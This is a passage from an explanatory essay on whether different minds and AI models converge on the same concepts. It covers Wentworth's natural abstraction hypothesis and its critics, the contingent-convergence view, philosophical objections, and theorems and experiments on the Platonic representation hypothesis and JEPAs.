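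Other critics pointed to differences between cultures. Kaj Sotala, another commenter, described traditional Polynesian navigators, who track their progress by imagining a third island and following its position against the stars. Some anthropologists assumed the island was a refuge in case of trouble, but the navigators sometimes used islands that didn't exist. The navigators had great difficulty with the bird's-eye maps that Western sailors take for granted. Both groups had human brains and crossed the same kind of sea, yet they had trouble even understanding each other's concepts, and an AI would presumably differ from us much more than they differed from each other.

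Wentworth replied that natural abstractions are roughly discrete. Minds may use different ones, depending on what they have seen and what they care about, but they choose from a common set with gaps between its members. People who have never encountered snow have no concept of it, but they soon form one if they move somewhere snowy. According to Wentworth, two people's concepts of snow shouldn't differ by an arbitrarily small amount. Discreteness would also help explain how babies learn words so quickly, since a couple of examples can pick out one member of a sparse set.

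One critic objected that concepts might shift with small changes in a mind's goals or senses. The critic's example was choosing the best 100 colours for reproducing a picture of a dog, where the best palette changes slightly if the dog turns its head or the software measures errors differently. Wentworth instead compared concepts to clusters of points on a graph. Different algorithms may put the centres of the clusters in slightly different places, but they will find two, three or six clusters, not a smooth range of options in between.

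According to this reply, concepts can differ a little, but the differences are small compared with the gaps between concepts, so nobody mistakes one for another. That seems right for snow, and it would be enough for most communication. It's less obviously right for a concept like justice. Another commenter expected human ideas of justice to depend as much on our social instincts and evolutionary history as on the world.

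The theorems about natural latents identify shared information, but they do not show how to divide it into concepts either. Suppose that X1 and X2 share two bits, a and b. The natural latent is the pair, which someone could describe by giving a and b, or by giving a and whether b matches it. Both descriptions contain the same information, and both pass the two tests for a natural latent.

Scientific concepts change, which raises a related difficulty. Filan asked about whales, which people once classed as fish. Wentworth told AXRP that words point to clusters with fuzzy edges, and that whales lie near the edges of two. Knowing about fish helps more in predicting the shape of a whale's body, while knowing about mammals helps more in predicting its metabolism and genes. Biologists prefer to group whales with mammals because that helps with more of the questions they ask. He gave a similar answer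 about legal terms. American law used to grant landowners everything above their land without limit, and lawmakers changed this after the invention of the aeroplane. Wentworth thought this corrected a poor definition of a concept that had stayed the same.

Each of these answers is plausible, but together they make the hypothesis hard to refute. If two minds use different concepts, a defender can say that they chose different members of the set, that the case lies at the edge of a cluster, or that somebody wrote a bad definition. One sceptic asked what would count as strong evidence against the hypothesis, if not examples of minds that had not converged. Wentworth has at least tried to narrow down which minds he means. In the AXRP interview he accepted that the mathematics did not yet address this, and he later proposed "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures", which would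 cover evolved brains and trained networks. An abstraction thermometer would help more, because researchers could use it to identify the natural abstractions before checking which minds used them.

### Gaps in the theory

In 2023, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a long review of Wentworth's work, which included their own proof of the telephone theorem. They found the general idea promising but thought he had proved much less of it than his writing suggested. Wentworth agreed with several of their criticisms.

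One objection concerned the way minds encode information. Cryptographers use functions that are easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. If Bob stores the output of such a function, his variable may determine Alice's in principle, but neither of them could ever carry out the translation. Information theory still treats the two variables as equivalent. Wentworth agreed that this was a real gap and said he was working on it. It still limits the 2025 theorems and matters a great deal to interpretability researchers, because the theorems guarantee that a translation exists but not that anyone can find it.

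They also objected that the definitions depend on how one divides the world into variables. If two particles are always either both to the left of some point or both to the right, their positions share information. But physicists often describe such a pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and those two quantities may share none. The three-bit example has the same problem. With the parts (c, d) and (c, e), the natural latent is c. If somebody instead divides the same bits into c and (d, e), the parts are independent, and the natural latent is a constant, which carries no information.

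Wentworth answered that physics supplies a preferred division, because things interact directly only with what is near them in space and time. Mixing the states of five distant places would be a strange way to define one variable, and an agent's senses don't normally deliver such mixtures. Jenner remained doubtful, because a centre of mass combines distant places and physicists can reasonably use it. The 2025 paper doesn't resolve the dispute, because Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob agree on the parts. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a later critique, discusses many of the same issues as another essay, which argues that natural abstractions depend on the observer. A related objection is that even temperature depends on how coarsely someone chooses to describe a gas.

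Another weakness of the telephone theorem is that it describes only what happens in the limit of infinite distance. A gear's speed matters to someone a few feet away but not to anyone in another galaxy, so an infinite limit would discard it along with most of the concepts people use. Wentworth agreed, and said the finite case had turned out to be harder than he expected. The later work on natural latents is a clear improvement because it requires only two parts of the world, at any distance, and gives explicit bounds on the errors.

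The reviewers' broadest complaint was that the theorems did not support the main claims. The theorems did not imply that the surviving information would fit into a small summary, or that many minds would learn it. Wentworth had described one such claim as basically proven, and conceded that he had been overexcited. He has also acknowledged that the theory can't yet deal with mathematics, even though numbers are among the concepts one would most expect different minds to share. Redundancy works for the colour of a bike, but it does not obviously work for the number three, since no single object in a group of three reveals how many there are.

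The review also noted that almost two years after Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis, no major test had appeared. He replied that he had run some fairly simple checks on networks that recognise handwritten digits, and that experiments are of little use until researchers know what to measure. That is a fair reason for caution, but it means the evidence for the empirical claim still comes largely from everyday examples and other people's experiments.

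### Condensation and other recent work

Sam Eisenstat, a mathematician whose aims resemble Wentworth's, has developed a theory of concepts called condensation. In *Condensation*, a review of the theory, Abram Demski contrasts it with Claude Shannon's information theory, which studies how to encode information when all of it has to be encoded. Condensation studies how to organize a store of information that people will consult with particular questions. A good store is compact, but it also lets them answer a typical question by looking up only a small part of it. In *condensation and relevance*, Demski writes that compression mixes all the information together, while condensation sorts it into separate droplets.

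In the three-bit example, suppose that people will sometimes ask for X1 = (c, d), sometimes for X2 = (c, e), and sometimes for both. If all three bits are in a single notebook, every reader has to read three bits, even to answer a question about two. If X1 and X2 each have a notebook, c appears in both, and a reader who wants everything has to read four bits. The best arrangement is a notebook for each bit, because then nobody reads more than necessary. The shared bit c therefore gets its own notebook.

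In this case, condensation picks out the same variable as the natural latent conditions, but by a different route. It also addresses how to divide a large body of information into pieces, which those conditions leave open. But the answer depends on which questions people will ask. Two minds with different interests might sort the same facts into different notebooks, so the theory does not remove the worry about goals that Sotala and others raised.

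The field remains small, with an estimated one to ten full-time-equivalent researchers, according to Shallow Review's overview *Natural abstractions*. Besides natural latents and condensation, the overview lists factored space models, a framework by Scott Garrabrant, Eisenstat and others for relating causes at different levels of abstraction. It also lists the PRH paper among the field's outputs.

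Wentworth and Lorell contribute theorems and worked examples, but no experiments on trained models. As evidence that minds converge in practice, they cite how quickly babies learn words, the human-readable features that researchers have found in neural networks, and the similarities that Huh and colleagues measured between models.

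## The view that convergence is contingent

Wentworth and Lorell cite cases in which learners agree with one another as evidence. Supporters of the contingent view accept that the learners agree, but attribute much of the agreement to their shared data, scale, sensors, architecture and training. If those had been different, the learners might have formed different concepts.

### Sharks, dolphins and apples

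The essay *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* explains the view by comparison with convergent evolution in biology. Sharks and dolphins have very similar bodies, although their ancestors looked nothing alike. The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit used the same example in an earlier essay, tracing dolphins back to *Pakicetus*, a four-legged mammal, and sharks to an early fish. Both lineages needed to move quickly through water without wasting energy, and few body shapes allow that.

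The shared shape also depends on an accident of history. Sharks and dolphins both have a backbone, which evolved only once. Squid and octopuses hunt in the same water under the same laws of physics, but they have no backbone and look very different. Biologists call this kind of dependence contingency.

According to the essay, minds likewise converge on an abstraction when they learn in similar environments, face similar pressures and have a limited number of good solutions. One of the strongest pressures is to limit computation. Describing an apple atom by atom takes about 10^25 numbers, whereas treating it as a single object takes a handful, such as its position and momentum. Computation uses resources in every physical system, so every learner benefits from simpler descriptions. On this view, brains, video-compression software and vision models should all treat bodies in space as objects.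 Arithmetic saves effort too, since anyone who knows that 3 + 2 = 5 doesn't have to learn it separately for sheep and coins.

Other concepts require learners to have more in common. The essay distinguishes four levels of shared environment and discusses which concepts aliens would have if they landed on Earth. The last column of the table applies the same reasoning to AI.

| What learners share | Concepts to expect in aliens | What follows for AI |
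|---|---|---|
| The same physics | Arithmetic, geometry, approximate objects, causes | Any system that models the physical world should have these |
| A similar scale (metres, seconds, kilograms) | Solids, liquids, containers, tools, obstacles, perhaps markets | Models of everyday scenes should have these, but a model of particle collisions might not |
| Similar senses | Some different concepts if the aliens rely on sonar or smell | A model trained on sonar might also differ from one trained on photographs |
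| Human-made data | Apples, chairs, money, smiles and promises, if the aliens study Earth | Current models should have these, because they learn from what people write and photograph |

On this account, we would expect a language model to have a concept of money, but not a system that had never encountered anything people had made.

The essay also predicts that concepts will depend on the design of the learner. Its main evidence is adversarial images, in which barely visible changes cause a classifier to label an image a toaster when people still see an apple. It adds that higher-level concepts probably depend on which lower-level ones a system has already learned, much as the shark's shape depends on its spine.

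The essay presents its hypothesis as the weaker claim. If the world fixes the concepts that all minds use, similar minds will share them, but similar minds could also share concepts for other reasons. Agreement between similar learners therefore can't show which hypothesis is right. The essay accepts natural latents as one source of convergence, where the world itself supplies a stable summary, but denies that they determine which abstractions a particular learner will use or how well those abstractions will survive a change in its training.

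### How universal the pressures are

Several readers doubted that the two hypotheses were really different. One commenter argued that the NAH relies only on pressures that nearly every learner faces, to predict well and to use little time and memory. If convergence required more shared pressures, the commenter said, the hypothesis would lose the strength that made it worth caring about. Another commenter on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* used its own analogy to argue against it. Wings evolved several times because physics limits the ways to fly, the commenter said, so the convergence of wings and the physics of flight are two aspects of the same phenomenon.

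The point about wings is right, and it narrows the disagreement, because the essay also describes economy as a nearly universal pressure. But the same pressure can produce different results in different circumstances, as the squid shows. The three-bit example from the theory of natural latents shows this more exactly. A learner that sees both X1 = (c, d) and X2 = (c, e) has a reason to single out c, the bit they share. A learner that sees only X1 has just as much reason to predict well and economise, but no reason to single out c, because in X1 alone c and d are two independent bits.

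So defenders of the NAH must also assume that most learners' observations overlap enough to pick out the same variables. This is plausible for solid objects, which can be seen, touched or located by sonar. The first commenter expected agents with different senses to share many abstractions and have a few of their own, and the essay's four levels would allow this. The disagreement is then about how far down the table learners share abstractions when they have less in common.

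If concepts are clusters of similar things, they depend on how similarity is measured. For example, two nearly black colours, one with a trace of red and the other with a trace of blue, are close together when measured by their amounts of red, green and blue light, but far apart when measured by hue. In an exchange about this, one commenter concluded that natural abstractions require a naturally best measure, whereas the contingent view requires only that learners happen to use similar measures.

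A defender replied that researchers studying natural abstractions use information theory so that they don't have to choose a measure of distance. Suppose two sources produce a scatter of dots, and someone stretches and bends the picture until no clusters are visible. A learner can still work out that there were two sources, as long as the distortion is reversible. This reply answers the objection about distance, but not the earlier one about how to divide the world into parts.

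### Who chooses the variables of a gas

The gas in a box is the NAH's best example, so it is a good test of whether the world determines which concepts observers form. One critic of both hypotheses, who trained in physics and the philosophy of physics, argues that even in this case the observer has to make choices.

The critic's main example is the entropy of a gas, which Ludwig Boltzmann defined by counting the microscopic arrangements that give the gas the same large-scale properties. Positions and speeds vary continuously, so there are infinitely many arrangements. To get a finite count, physicists divide the possibilities into small cells and count the cells, which is called coarse-graining. Classical mechanics doesn't determine the size of the cells. The critic infers that observers with different interests or instruments could choose different cells and arrive at different large-scale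 variables. Without coarse-graining, the entropy of an isolated gas never changes, so its growth also seems to depend on the level of description.

This is a fair point about entropy, but it doesn't apply to the variables in Wentworth's example. Suppose one physicist's cells give each ball 1,000 possible places in the box and another's give it a million. They will calculate different entropies. But if the gas expands to fill a box twice as large, both numbers of places double, so the physicists agree on how much the entropy has risen. Their choice of cells doesn't affect the energy, the number of balls or the volume.

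An observer could track something else, such as the number of balls in the left half of the box. If all the balls start on the left, this number is informative for a while. After enough collisions, the balls are spread roughly evenly wherever they started, so the original number no longer helps to predict anything, while the energy remains useful to any observer. To that extent, chaos and the conservation laws determine which variables are useful.

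The observer still matters, though less than the critic suggests. The laws of motion preserve information, so an observer who knew every particle's exact position and velocity could predict the gas without a summary. But collisions magnify errors so quickly that any observer with finite instruments soon needs a summary.

The choice also depends on how far ahead the observer wants to predict. Over a fraction of a second, it helps to know about air currents. Over a month, heat leaks through the walls of any real box, and the temperature of the room becomes more useful than the gas's initial energy. The observer's senses and interests matter too. Suppose half the balls are red and half are blue, and both kinds bounce identically. The number of red balls never changes, so chaos can't erase it, but an observer who can't see colour has no use for it. Physics therefore leaves only a few lasting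 variables, and the observer's timescale, senses and interests determine which of them are worth tracking.

The critic also objects that temperature has no single microscopic basis. In an ordinary gas it corresponds to the average kinetic energy of the molecules, but the radiation in a hot oven also has a temperature and contains no molecules. The critic takes this to show that temperature is a useful summary and not a natural division of the world. It could equally count in favour of the NAH, because one concept works for very different systems. Physics also helps determine which variables are needed to describe the radiation. The oven's walls constantly emit and absorb photons, so the number of photons isn't conserved, and energy and volume are enough.

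Another objection is based on the fact that the laws governing the balls work equally well backwards in time. To explain why gases spread out and settle down but don't spontaneously separate, many physicists and philosophers assume that the universe began in a state of very low entropy. If they are right, the gas's behaviour depends on the history of the universe as well as on the gas itself. But this is a weak argument for dependence on the observer, because every observer shares the same past.

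### A patchwork of theories

The critic's second argument is that physics as a whole doesn't provide a single description for minds to converge on. Newtonian mechanics, quantum mechanics and general relativity each work within a certain range, and no established theory covers them all. The transition from one theory to another isn't always smooth, either.

For example, sunlight forms bright lines on the floor of a swimming pool where many rays come together. Ray optics predicts infinite brightness along these lines, but the brightness is finite, and very close up the lines show fringes caused by the wave nature of light. The philosopher Robert Batterman argues that explaining such patterns takes ideas from both ray and wave optics. Similarly, to show rigorously that Einstein's theory of gravity reduces to Newton's, mathematicians first had to rewrite Newton's theory in a geometric form he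 never used. The critic concludes that a model trained at one scale may learn concepts that don't combine neatly with those learned at another.

This argument challenges the hope of a single, simple set of concepts for everything. It threatens the formal version of the PRH less, because a table of how often events occur together doesn't require a unified theory of them. It also leaves much of the NAH intact, because any mind working at a given scale may still find the same concepts, even if different scales need different ones. For example, an engineer uses rays to design a lens and waves to explain an interference fringe because each suits the task, not out of personal preference.

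### What the agreement is about

Several philosophical papers from 2026 accept that models agree but question what their agreement reveals. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, separate five claims that they think Huh and colleagues run together:

- Representations in different languages and modalities share a common structure.
- The amount of shared structure is growing.
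- The shared structure is accurate.
- It is becoming more accurate.
- It captures the fundamental structure of reality.

They defend the first claim and reject the last, which does not follow from any of the others. They take no firm position on the remaining three, though they think considerable evidence supports growth.

Proponents of this view give the example of dragons. A model trained on English places "dragon" near "serpent" and "monster", and a model trained on Portuguese does the same with the corresponding words. Images of dragons also resemble images of serpents. The models share this structure even though dragons don't exist. Even words for real things, such as "hot" and "cold", may partly describe the observer. If someone warms one hand and cools the other, then puts both in water at room temperature, the water feels cold to the warmed hand and hot to the cooled one.

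Ramidi and Scharp explain the agreement through metasemantics, the study of why representations mean what they do. People encounter mountains, trails and tents together, so they write about and photograph them together. Models trained on the text learn similar patterns to models trained on the photographs, because both kinds of data reflect the world as people experience it.

The dragon example is a good objection to the claim about fundamental reality. It is weaker against the modest version of the PRH, which treats an "event" as only a label linking observations, because someone telling a story about a dragon is also an event. But accepting this defence means conceding a good deal to the contingent view, because part of the "reality" that models converge on then consists of stories that people tell.

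*Reality and Practice* offers a similar explanation based on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. On this reading, categories are useful compressions whose members are linked by family resemblance, meaning overlapping similarities with no feature common to all. Images and words match because people use both in the same activities, within the limits of physics. The shared structure reflects those activities at a particular time, and they keep changing. Photographs from 1980 often show telephones with cords on hall tables, while recent ones show them in people's hands. Models trained on the same set of photographs might agree with one another, but they would be converging on the habits of that period.

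Koepke and colleagues extend the contrast to other species by contrasting a single Platonic ideal with many *Umwelten*, the worlds that different animals perceive. They cite Wittgenstein's remark that we couldn't understand a lion even if it could talk, which they take to mean that its goals and perceptions are too unlike ours.

What any one representation is about is a separate question. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) apply to machine learning a problem the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about minds. Suppose a state inside a system occurs when a dog is present, but also when there is a horse in poor light. The state might represent dogs and sometimes be inaccurate, or it might represent "a dog, or a horse in poor light" and always be accurate. The correlations are the same in both cases, so they can't show which description is right. Alignment scores have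 the same limitation, since they compare patterns of activity without showing what those patterns stand for.

One common answer is that the content of a state depends on its function. A state represents dogs, for example, if its function is to help the system deal with dogs. Early versions derived functions from evolution, and so would exclude AI systems. Landau and Keren prefer the philosopher Nicholas Shea's version, in which learning and feedback can also establish a function. They therefore recommend examining what the rest of a network does with a representation, which is part of what mechanistic interpretability studies.

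Landau and Keren also cite *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026), which found that correcting for network size removes most of the apparent convergence on global measures, but not the agreement about nearest neighbours. The correction helps rule out chance agreement, but it can't solve Fodor's problem. Landau and Keren accept that models may be converging on a shared statistical model of their observations, but they object to treating that as proof that the models represent reality itself.

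### Data that people made

The critic's third argument is that every observation is made from some standpoint. Every measurement involves a physical interaction at some scale, as when a thermometer takes a little heat from a bath. People also need a theory to decide what to measure. Physicists built the Large Hadron Collider partly because their theory predicted the Higgs boson, and they used that theory to choose the energies at which to run it.

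Human senses and choices also shape the data used to train AI. Ramidi and Scharp point out that ordinary photographs record only the wavelengths people can see, about 380 to 780 nanometres. JPEG compression discards details people rarely notice, and recording equipment is suited to the range of human hearing. People also choose which scenes to photograph and which subjects to write about.

The critic's fourth argument is that present models agree because they learn from the same human-scale, human-made data with similar algorithms. The internet's text and images aren't independent views of the world. A system trained only on quantum simulations, or on the large-scale structure of the universe, might learn concepts with no everyday counterpart.

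This argument weakens the evidence for the PRH more than the other three do, because that evidence depends heavily on comparisons between images and text. Even so, people don't create every pattern in the data they collect. A photographer who chooses to photograph a dog doesn't decide that its legs move with its body or that its shadow falls away from the sun. Human choices probably influence which things get names more than which features occur together.

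Ramidi and Scharp also raise the possibility that the shared structure comes from the human brain. In blind people, the visual cortex can process Braille, which suggests that the brain may organise many kinds of input in much the same way. This could explain similarities between languages and recordings of brain activity. It explains photographs less convincingly, because a photographer chooses the scene but light determines most of the pixels. Ramidi and Scharp also suggest that some of the structure may reflect conditions on Earth, such as its gravity and atmosphere, so minds that developed elsewhere might not share it.

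A defender of convergence can answer that these are problems with narrow datasets. If developers combined photographs with satellite images, medical scans, protein structures and every other kind of data, the peculiarities of each source should matter less, and a capable enough system should converge on what the sources have in common. The critic replies that all these sources still depend on human instruments and decisions about what to record, so combining them produces a fuller picture of the world as people measure it. And if physics is a patchwork, even the combined data may not yield a single set of concepts.

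Taken strictly, the first part of this reply is too broad. All evidence comes through some instrument, so no dataset could count against it, and the same doubt would apply to human science. It is more useful as a reason to vary the human contribution and see which concepts models still learn. If models trained separately on infrared images, sonar and touch all learned to represent solid objects, the concept would depend little on any one of those senses.

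Ramidi and Scharp propose several tests of this kind. Researchers could compare models trained on data from different cultures, or compare human data with recordings from the brains of other primates. They could also build a simulated world whose underlying variables they know, and generate images, sounds and descriptions from it. They could then add noise to one kind of data, or remove part of it, to test when separately trained models still recover the same variables. Wentworth similarly proposed training learners in simulated worlds in 2021. A test that varied the learners' senses and designs as well as their data would bear directly on his disagreement with the contingent view.

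## Whether either hypothesis implies the other

The two hypotheses define agreement between models differently. Under the PRH, two models agree if they assign the same similarities to pairs of inputs. Under the formal version of the NAH, they agree if someone who knows one model's latent variable can work out the other's. Either kind of agreement can occur without the other, so neither hypothesis implies the other.

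| | PRH, with the PMI kernel as endpoint | NAH, with natural latents |
|---|---|---|
| Shared object | A kernel over inputs | A latent variable over the parts of a system |
| Main assumptions | Observations correspond one-to-one with events | The agents make the same predictions about what they observe, and each agent's latent mediates between the parts |
| Left undetermined | The rotation of the space | The labels of the latent's values |
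| Humans in the claim? | No | Not in the theorems, but human-compatibility is one of the NAH's three claims |

The assumptions play similar roles. Alice and Bob have to predict the same observations, whereas a vision model learns from pixels and a language model from words. If every caption corresponded to exactly one picture, we could replace each caption with its picture, and both models would be describing the same data. Real captions can fit more than one picture, so the theorems about natural latents don't strictly apply to comparisons between images and text.

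The conclusions differ more. Huh and colleagues derive what one type of learner ends up with, while Wentworth and Lorell prove what one agent can recover from another's variables, however the other agent came by them. Natural latents also need structure that kernels don't. For example, two bits that agree 90% of the time have no exact natural latent, but two models could still assign identical similarities between the four combinations of those bits.

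### Equal kernels with different concepts

Suppose that a model represents four objects with two numbers each, the first for colour and the second for shape. A second model's vectors are the same ones rotated by 45 degrees:

| Object | Original | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| Red square | (1, −1) | (1.41, 0) |
| Blue circle | (−1, 1) | (−1.41, 0) |
| Blue square | (−1, −1) | (0, −1.41) |

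The kernels are identical. In both models, an object's similarity is 2 with itself, 0 with an object that differs in one respect, and −2 with one that differs in both. But neither number in the rotated model stands for colour or shape. The first is high for red squares, low for blue circles, and zero for the other two objects.

A probe can still recover both concepts from the rotated model. The sum of the two numbers is 1.41 for red objects and −1.41 for blue ones, and the second number minus the first gives the shape in the same way. In general, if two models have the same kernel, one model's vectors are a rotation or reflection of the other's, so any linear probe for the first has a counterpart for the second that recovers the same concept.

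They don't guarantee that the models use the same concepts. Suppose the next layer in each model uses only the first number. The original model then sorts objects by colour, while the rotated model separates red squares from blue circles and treats red circles and blue squares alike. The rotated model still contains information about colour, but colour affects the output only in combination with shape.

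Availability is also a matter of degree. Xu (2026), in *Good Views Are Not Enough*, trained small encoders in a world with two scenes, each appearing in two forms. All 20 encoders gave the four cases distinct outputs, but the smallest gap was about 8 × 10⁻¹⁶. A perfect reader could use that difference, but a little noise would erase it.

Most measurements of the PRH compare activations, so they measure what information is available in a model. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, instead compared the directions that affect a model's output. For each word, they estimated which small change to a layer's activations most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, either immediately or later in the text. They built kernels from these directions for 1,456 words and compared the kernels across 23 language models from five families.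 In late layers, models from different families had an average CKA of 0.78, compared with 0.002 with the words shuffled. The fixed vectors that models use to score words at the output already had a CKA of 0.64, so the intermediate layers account for only part of the agreement.

They also tested whether these directions have the same effect in another model. They took the direction from "dog" to "elephant" in a text-only model and applied a rotation fitted on other words. When they added the result to a vision-language model's representation of a dog photograph, the model's output described an elephant.

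This gives better evidence than a probe about what a model uses, but like a probe, the method can find only concepts that people have already named. Adding a direction also shows only that a model can respond to it, which doesn't establish that the model relies on it in normal operation.

### A shared variable with different kernels

The converse also fails, because models can share a natural latent and still have different kernels. In the three-bit example, c is the natural latent of X1 = (c, d) and X2 = (c, e). Write each bit as 1 or −1, and suppose that two models represent X1. Model A uses the vector (c, 3d) and model B uses (3c, d). The distances from any one object to the other three are:

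| Other object | Distance in model A | Distance in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Differs in c only | 2 | 6 |
| Differs in d only | 6 | 2 |
| Differs in both | 6.3 | 6.3 |

Each object's nearest neighbour differs between the two models, so the mutual nearest-neighbour score for k = 1 is 0, whereas neighbours chosen at random would score one third on average. CKA is also low, at about 0.22. Yet the sign of the first number gives c exactly in both models.

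If k is 2, the score jumps from 0 to 1, because both lists then contain the same two objects. The jump is this large only because the set is so small, but the underlying problem also arises with larger sets. A kernel gives more weight to variables that push the vectors further apart. The definition of a natural latent contains no such weights, so two models can share the variable but differ in how much it affects similarity.

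Two ideal language models could contain the same information and still differ in which inputs they place closest together. Balestriero and LeCun prove that, in an idealised setting, next-token prediction determines a model's representation at best up to an invertible linear map. Such a map can stretch a space as well as rotate it, for example by multiplying the first number in every vector by three and dividing the second by three, and stretching can change which vectors are neighbours. *Social-JEPA* (2026) makes a similar point about networks that learn to predict one vector from another, since the predictor can compensate for any such stretching. Although the objective alone doesn't favour any of these equivalent representations, actual training may.

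### Kernel alignment as evidence for the NAH

Wentworth and Lorell nevertheless cite Huh and colleagues in support of convergence. Unlike their evidence from babies and human-readable features, this work concerns only AI systems. They pair it with the finding that researchers can often graft or merge parts of different networks. From all their evidence, they conclude that convergence seems to be the default, at least to a large extent. The work of Huh and colleagues bears on the NAH's convergence claim but not on its other two claims, human-compatibility and abstractability.

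Even for convergence, the evidence is indirect. Wentworth and Lorell write that modern networks "largely converge on common internal representations", which is a strong reading of a top score of 0.16. The example with models A and B partly supports their claim, because it shows that models can share latents and still get a low score. By the same reasoning, though, a high score wouldn't establish that they share latents. Wentworth's proposed experiments in simulated worlds would be a more direct test, especially if researchers also checked whether the models use the known variable.

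### A theorem about paired views

The theorem that Balestriero and LeCun published in October 2026 comes closer to connecting the two hypotheses. It concerns joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which learn by giving similar vectors to the two inputs in a positive pair instead of predicting pixels or words. A second part of the objective prevents the network from giving every input the same vector.

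The theorem has three main conditions:

- The world has a finite number of states, and each kind of observation corresponds one-to-one with those states.
- The positive pairs in every modality connect the same states equally often.
- The training objective has only one best solution, apart from rotations.

Under these conditions, all ideally trained JEPAs learn the same representation of the world up to a rotation, even if one was trained only on images and another only on text. This is because observations match states one-to-one, so one can rewrite both training problems in terms of states. The rewritten problems are identical and therefore have the same solution.

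The argument depends heavily on the third condition. Balestriero and LeCun prove that it holds for one version of the objective, which uses squared distances and a whitening constraint. Whitening requires each number in the representation to have a mean of zero and a variance of one, and no two numbers to be correlated. A network whose representation has k numbers then learns the k uncorrelated features that change least between the two members of a pair. The solution is unique up to rotation if the kth most stable feature is strictly more stable than the next one. If the two are tied, different networks can learn different features.

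The theorem suggests that alignment depends on the choice of pairs. Balestriero and LeCun call two observations of one scene, such as two people's captions for a photograph, "good views". Two altered copies of the same caption are "bad views" because they share its wording as well as its content. They argue that next-token prediction resembles learning from bad views, since the start of a document and its continuation share an author and a style.

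To test this, they trained text models on the descriptions of web images and compared them with DINOv2 on the Wikipedia test from the original PRH experiments. All the models in this table have 109 million parameters except Qwen2.5-72B, which has about 72 billion:

| Text model | Training samples | Score |
|---|---|---|
| JEPA with good views | 21.6 million | 0.109 |
| Next-token prediction | 900 million | 0.111 |
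| JEPA with bad views | 900 million | 0.088 |
| JEPA with good views | 900 million | 0.184 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | A separate corpus of about 18 trillion tokens | 0.154 |

The claim that good views need 42 times fewer samples comes from the first two rows. That figure probably overstates the advantage, because each good-view sample contained three texts, making the saving in tokens 14-fold. Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, also objects that the comparison relies on a single checkpoint and does not separate the effect of the method from that of repeated data. A fairer comparison used smaller models with the same number of samples, and good views still scored higher, 0.108 to 0.071.

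The comparison with the 72-billion-parameter model depends somewhat on the run. A fourth run, with a different setting for the part of the objective that prevents collapse, scored only 0.121. The four runs averaged 0.168, still above the score of every language model tested. If anything, this weakens the link between alignment and general competence, since a small model trained only to match descriptions aligned better with vision than far more capable language models did.

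The training texts also contained some visual information. An image captioner wrote two of the three descriptions of each image, and its vision component was CLIP, which was trained on images and text together. When the researchers paired the original web text with a text-only paraphrase, the score was 0.060, compared with 0.107 for the captioner's descriptions. The comparisons between good and bad views are more reliable because both models were trained on the same texts.

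A smaller experiment helps separate the effect of the training objective from that of the information in the data. On Flickr photographs with five human captions each, the model trained with good views scored 0.062 and the one trained with next-token prediction scored 0.042. Giving the next-token model two captions of the same photograph together raised its score only to 0.043. Access to matching captions was not enough, and the model seems to have needed an objective that rewarded finding what they had in common.

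### Whether a second view supplies redundancy

The condition for good views closely resembles the redundancy condition for natural latents. If a JEPA gives both views in every pair exactly the same vector, either view alone determines that vector. The wording of a caption fails this test, because another person would word it differently.

Balestriero and LeCun measured something close to this on the Flickr captions. On a scale from 0 to 1, they estimated how much the scene, rather than a particular caption, explained each model's representation. The estimates were 0.80 for good views, 0.66 for bad views and 0.61 for next-token prediction. Alignment with vision followed the same order.

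But redundancy alone doesn't make models agree. Li considers what follows if "two observations of one scene" means two observations of exactly the same state. Suppose that there are three equally common scenes, and that each of two networks represents a scene with a single number:

| Scene | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.71 | 1.22 |
| Wolf | 0.71 | −1.22 |
| Car | −1.41 | 0 |

Each network gives the same number to any two photographs of the same scene, so each has zero prediction error. Both also satisfy the whitening constraint. But network 1 separates the animals from the car, while network 2 separates the dog from the wolf and puts the car in between. The two sets of numbers are uncorrelated, so changing the sign, the only rotation or reflection available in one dimension, cannot make them match. Li proves that the same failure occurs whenever the representation is too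 small to distinguish all the states. In those cases the theorem's third condition fails, so the theorem does not apply.

Each network's number meets the redundancy condition for a natural latent but not the mediation condition. It can be worked out from either photograph, but it doesn't account for everything the two photographs share. The identity of the scene does, and representing three scenes fully takes two numbers. With two numbers, every ideal network places the scenes at the corners of an equilateral triangle, so the networks agree up to rotation. But the dog is then as far from the wolf as from the car, so the kernel shows only whether two photographs are of the same scene.

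For a kernel to put dogs near wolves, some pairs have to connect different scenes. If a dog is sometimes paired with a wolf, network 2 makes errors on those pairs and network 1 doesn't. Every ideal network with one number then learns network 1's solution or its mirror image. The formal theorem allows such pairs, and Li accepts that it may hold for them. The difficulty is with the simpler description of good views as two observations of one scene.

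The two theories can coincide, as in one of Balestriero and LeCun's simulated worlds, which has five classes of six states each. On Li's reading, any two states from the same class can form a positive pair. The class is then an exact natural latent, because either member of the pair identifies it and, once it is known, one member provides no further information about the other. A JEPA is guaranteed to learn this latent, but only if its representation has exactly four numbers. Four are enough to distinguish five classes, and no other size gives this world the gap that the theorem requires. With three numbers, networks could keep different parts of the information about classes, and with five, each would have to add an arbitrary feature.

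None of the experiments on real data meets the theorem's conditions, as Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge. A caption leaves out much of what is in a photograph, so it doesn't determine the scene. This may help alignment, because a caption such as "a dog on a beach" fits many photographs and so connects similar scenes. Trimming captions to short fragments improved alignment, and raised the share of images matched to the right caption from 19% to about 25%. The researchers attribute this to fragments sharing only the common content of a scene, but it could also be because fragments fit more scenes.

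The experiments also replaced whitening with a penalty that pushes the representation towards a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, and the theorem assumes rather than proves that the solution is then unique. Xu constructed worlds in which it isn't. The simplest has two scenes with two forms each. A network that ignores the forms produces only two values, which match a bell curve poorly. Spreading the forms out gives four values, which match it better, and this outweighs the extra prediction error. The best solutions therefore keep details that the two views don't share, so redundancy fails even with good views. Xu designed these small worlds to produce the failure, so they don't show how often it happens in practice.

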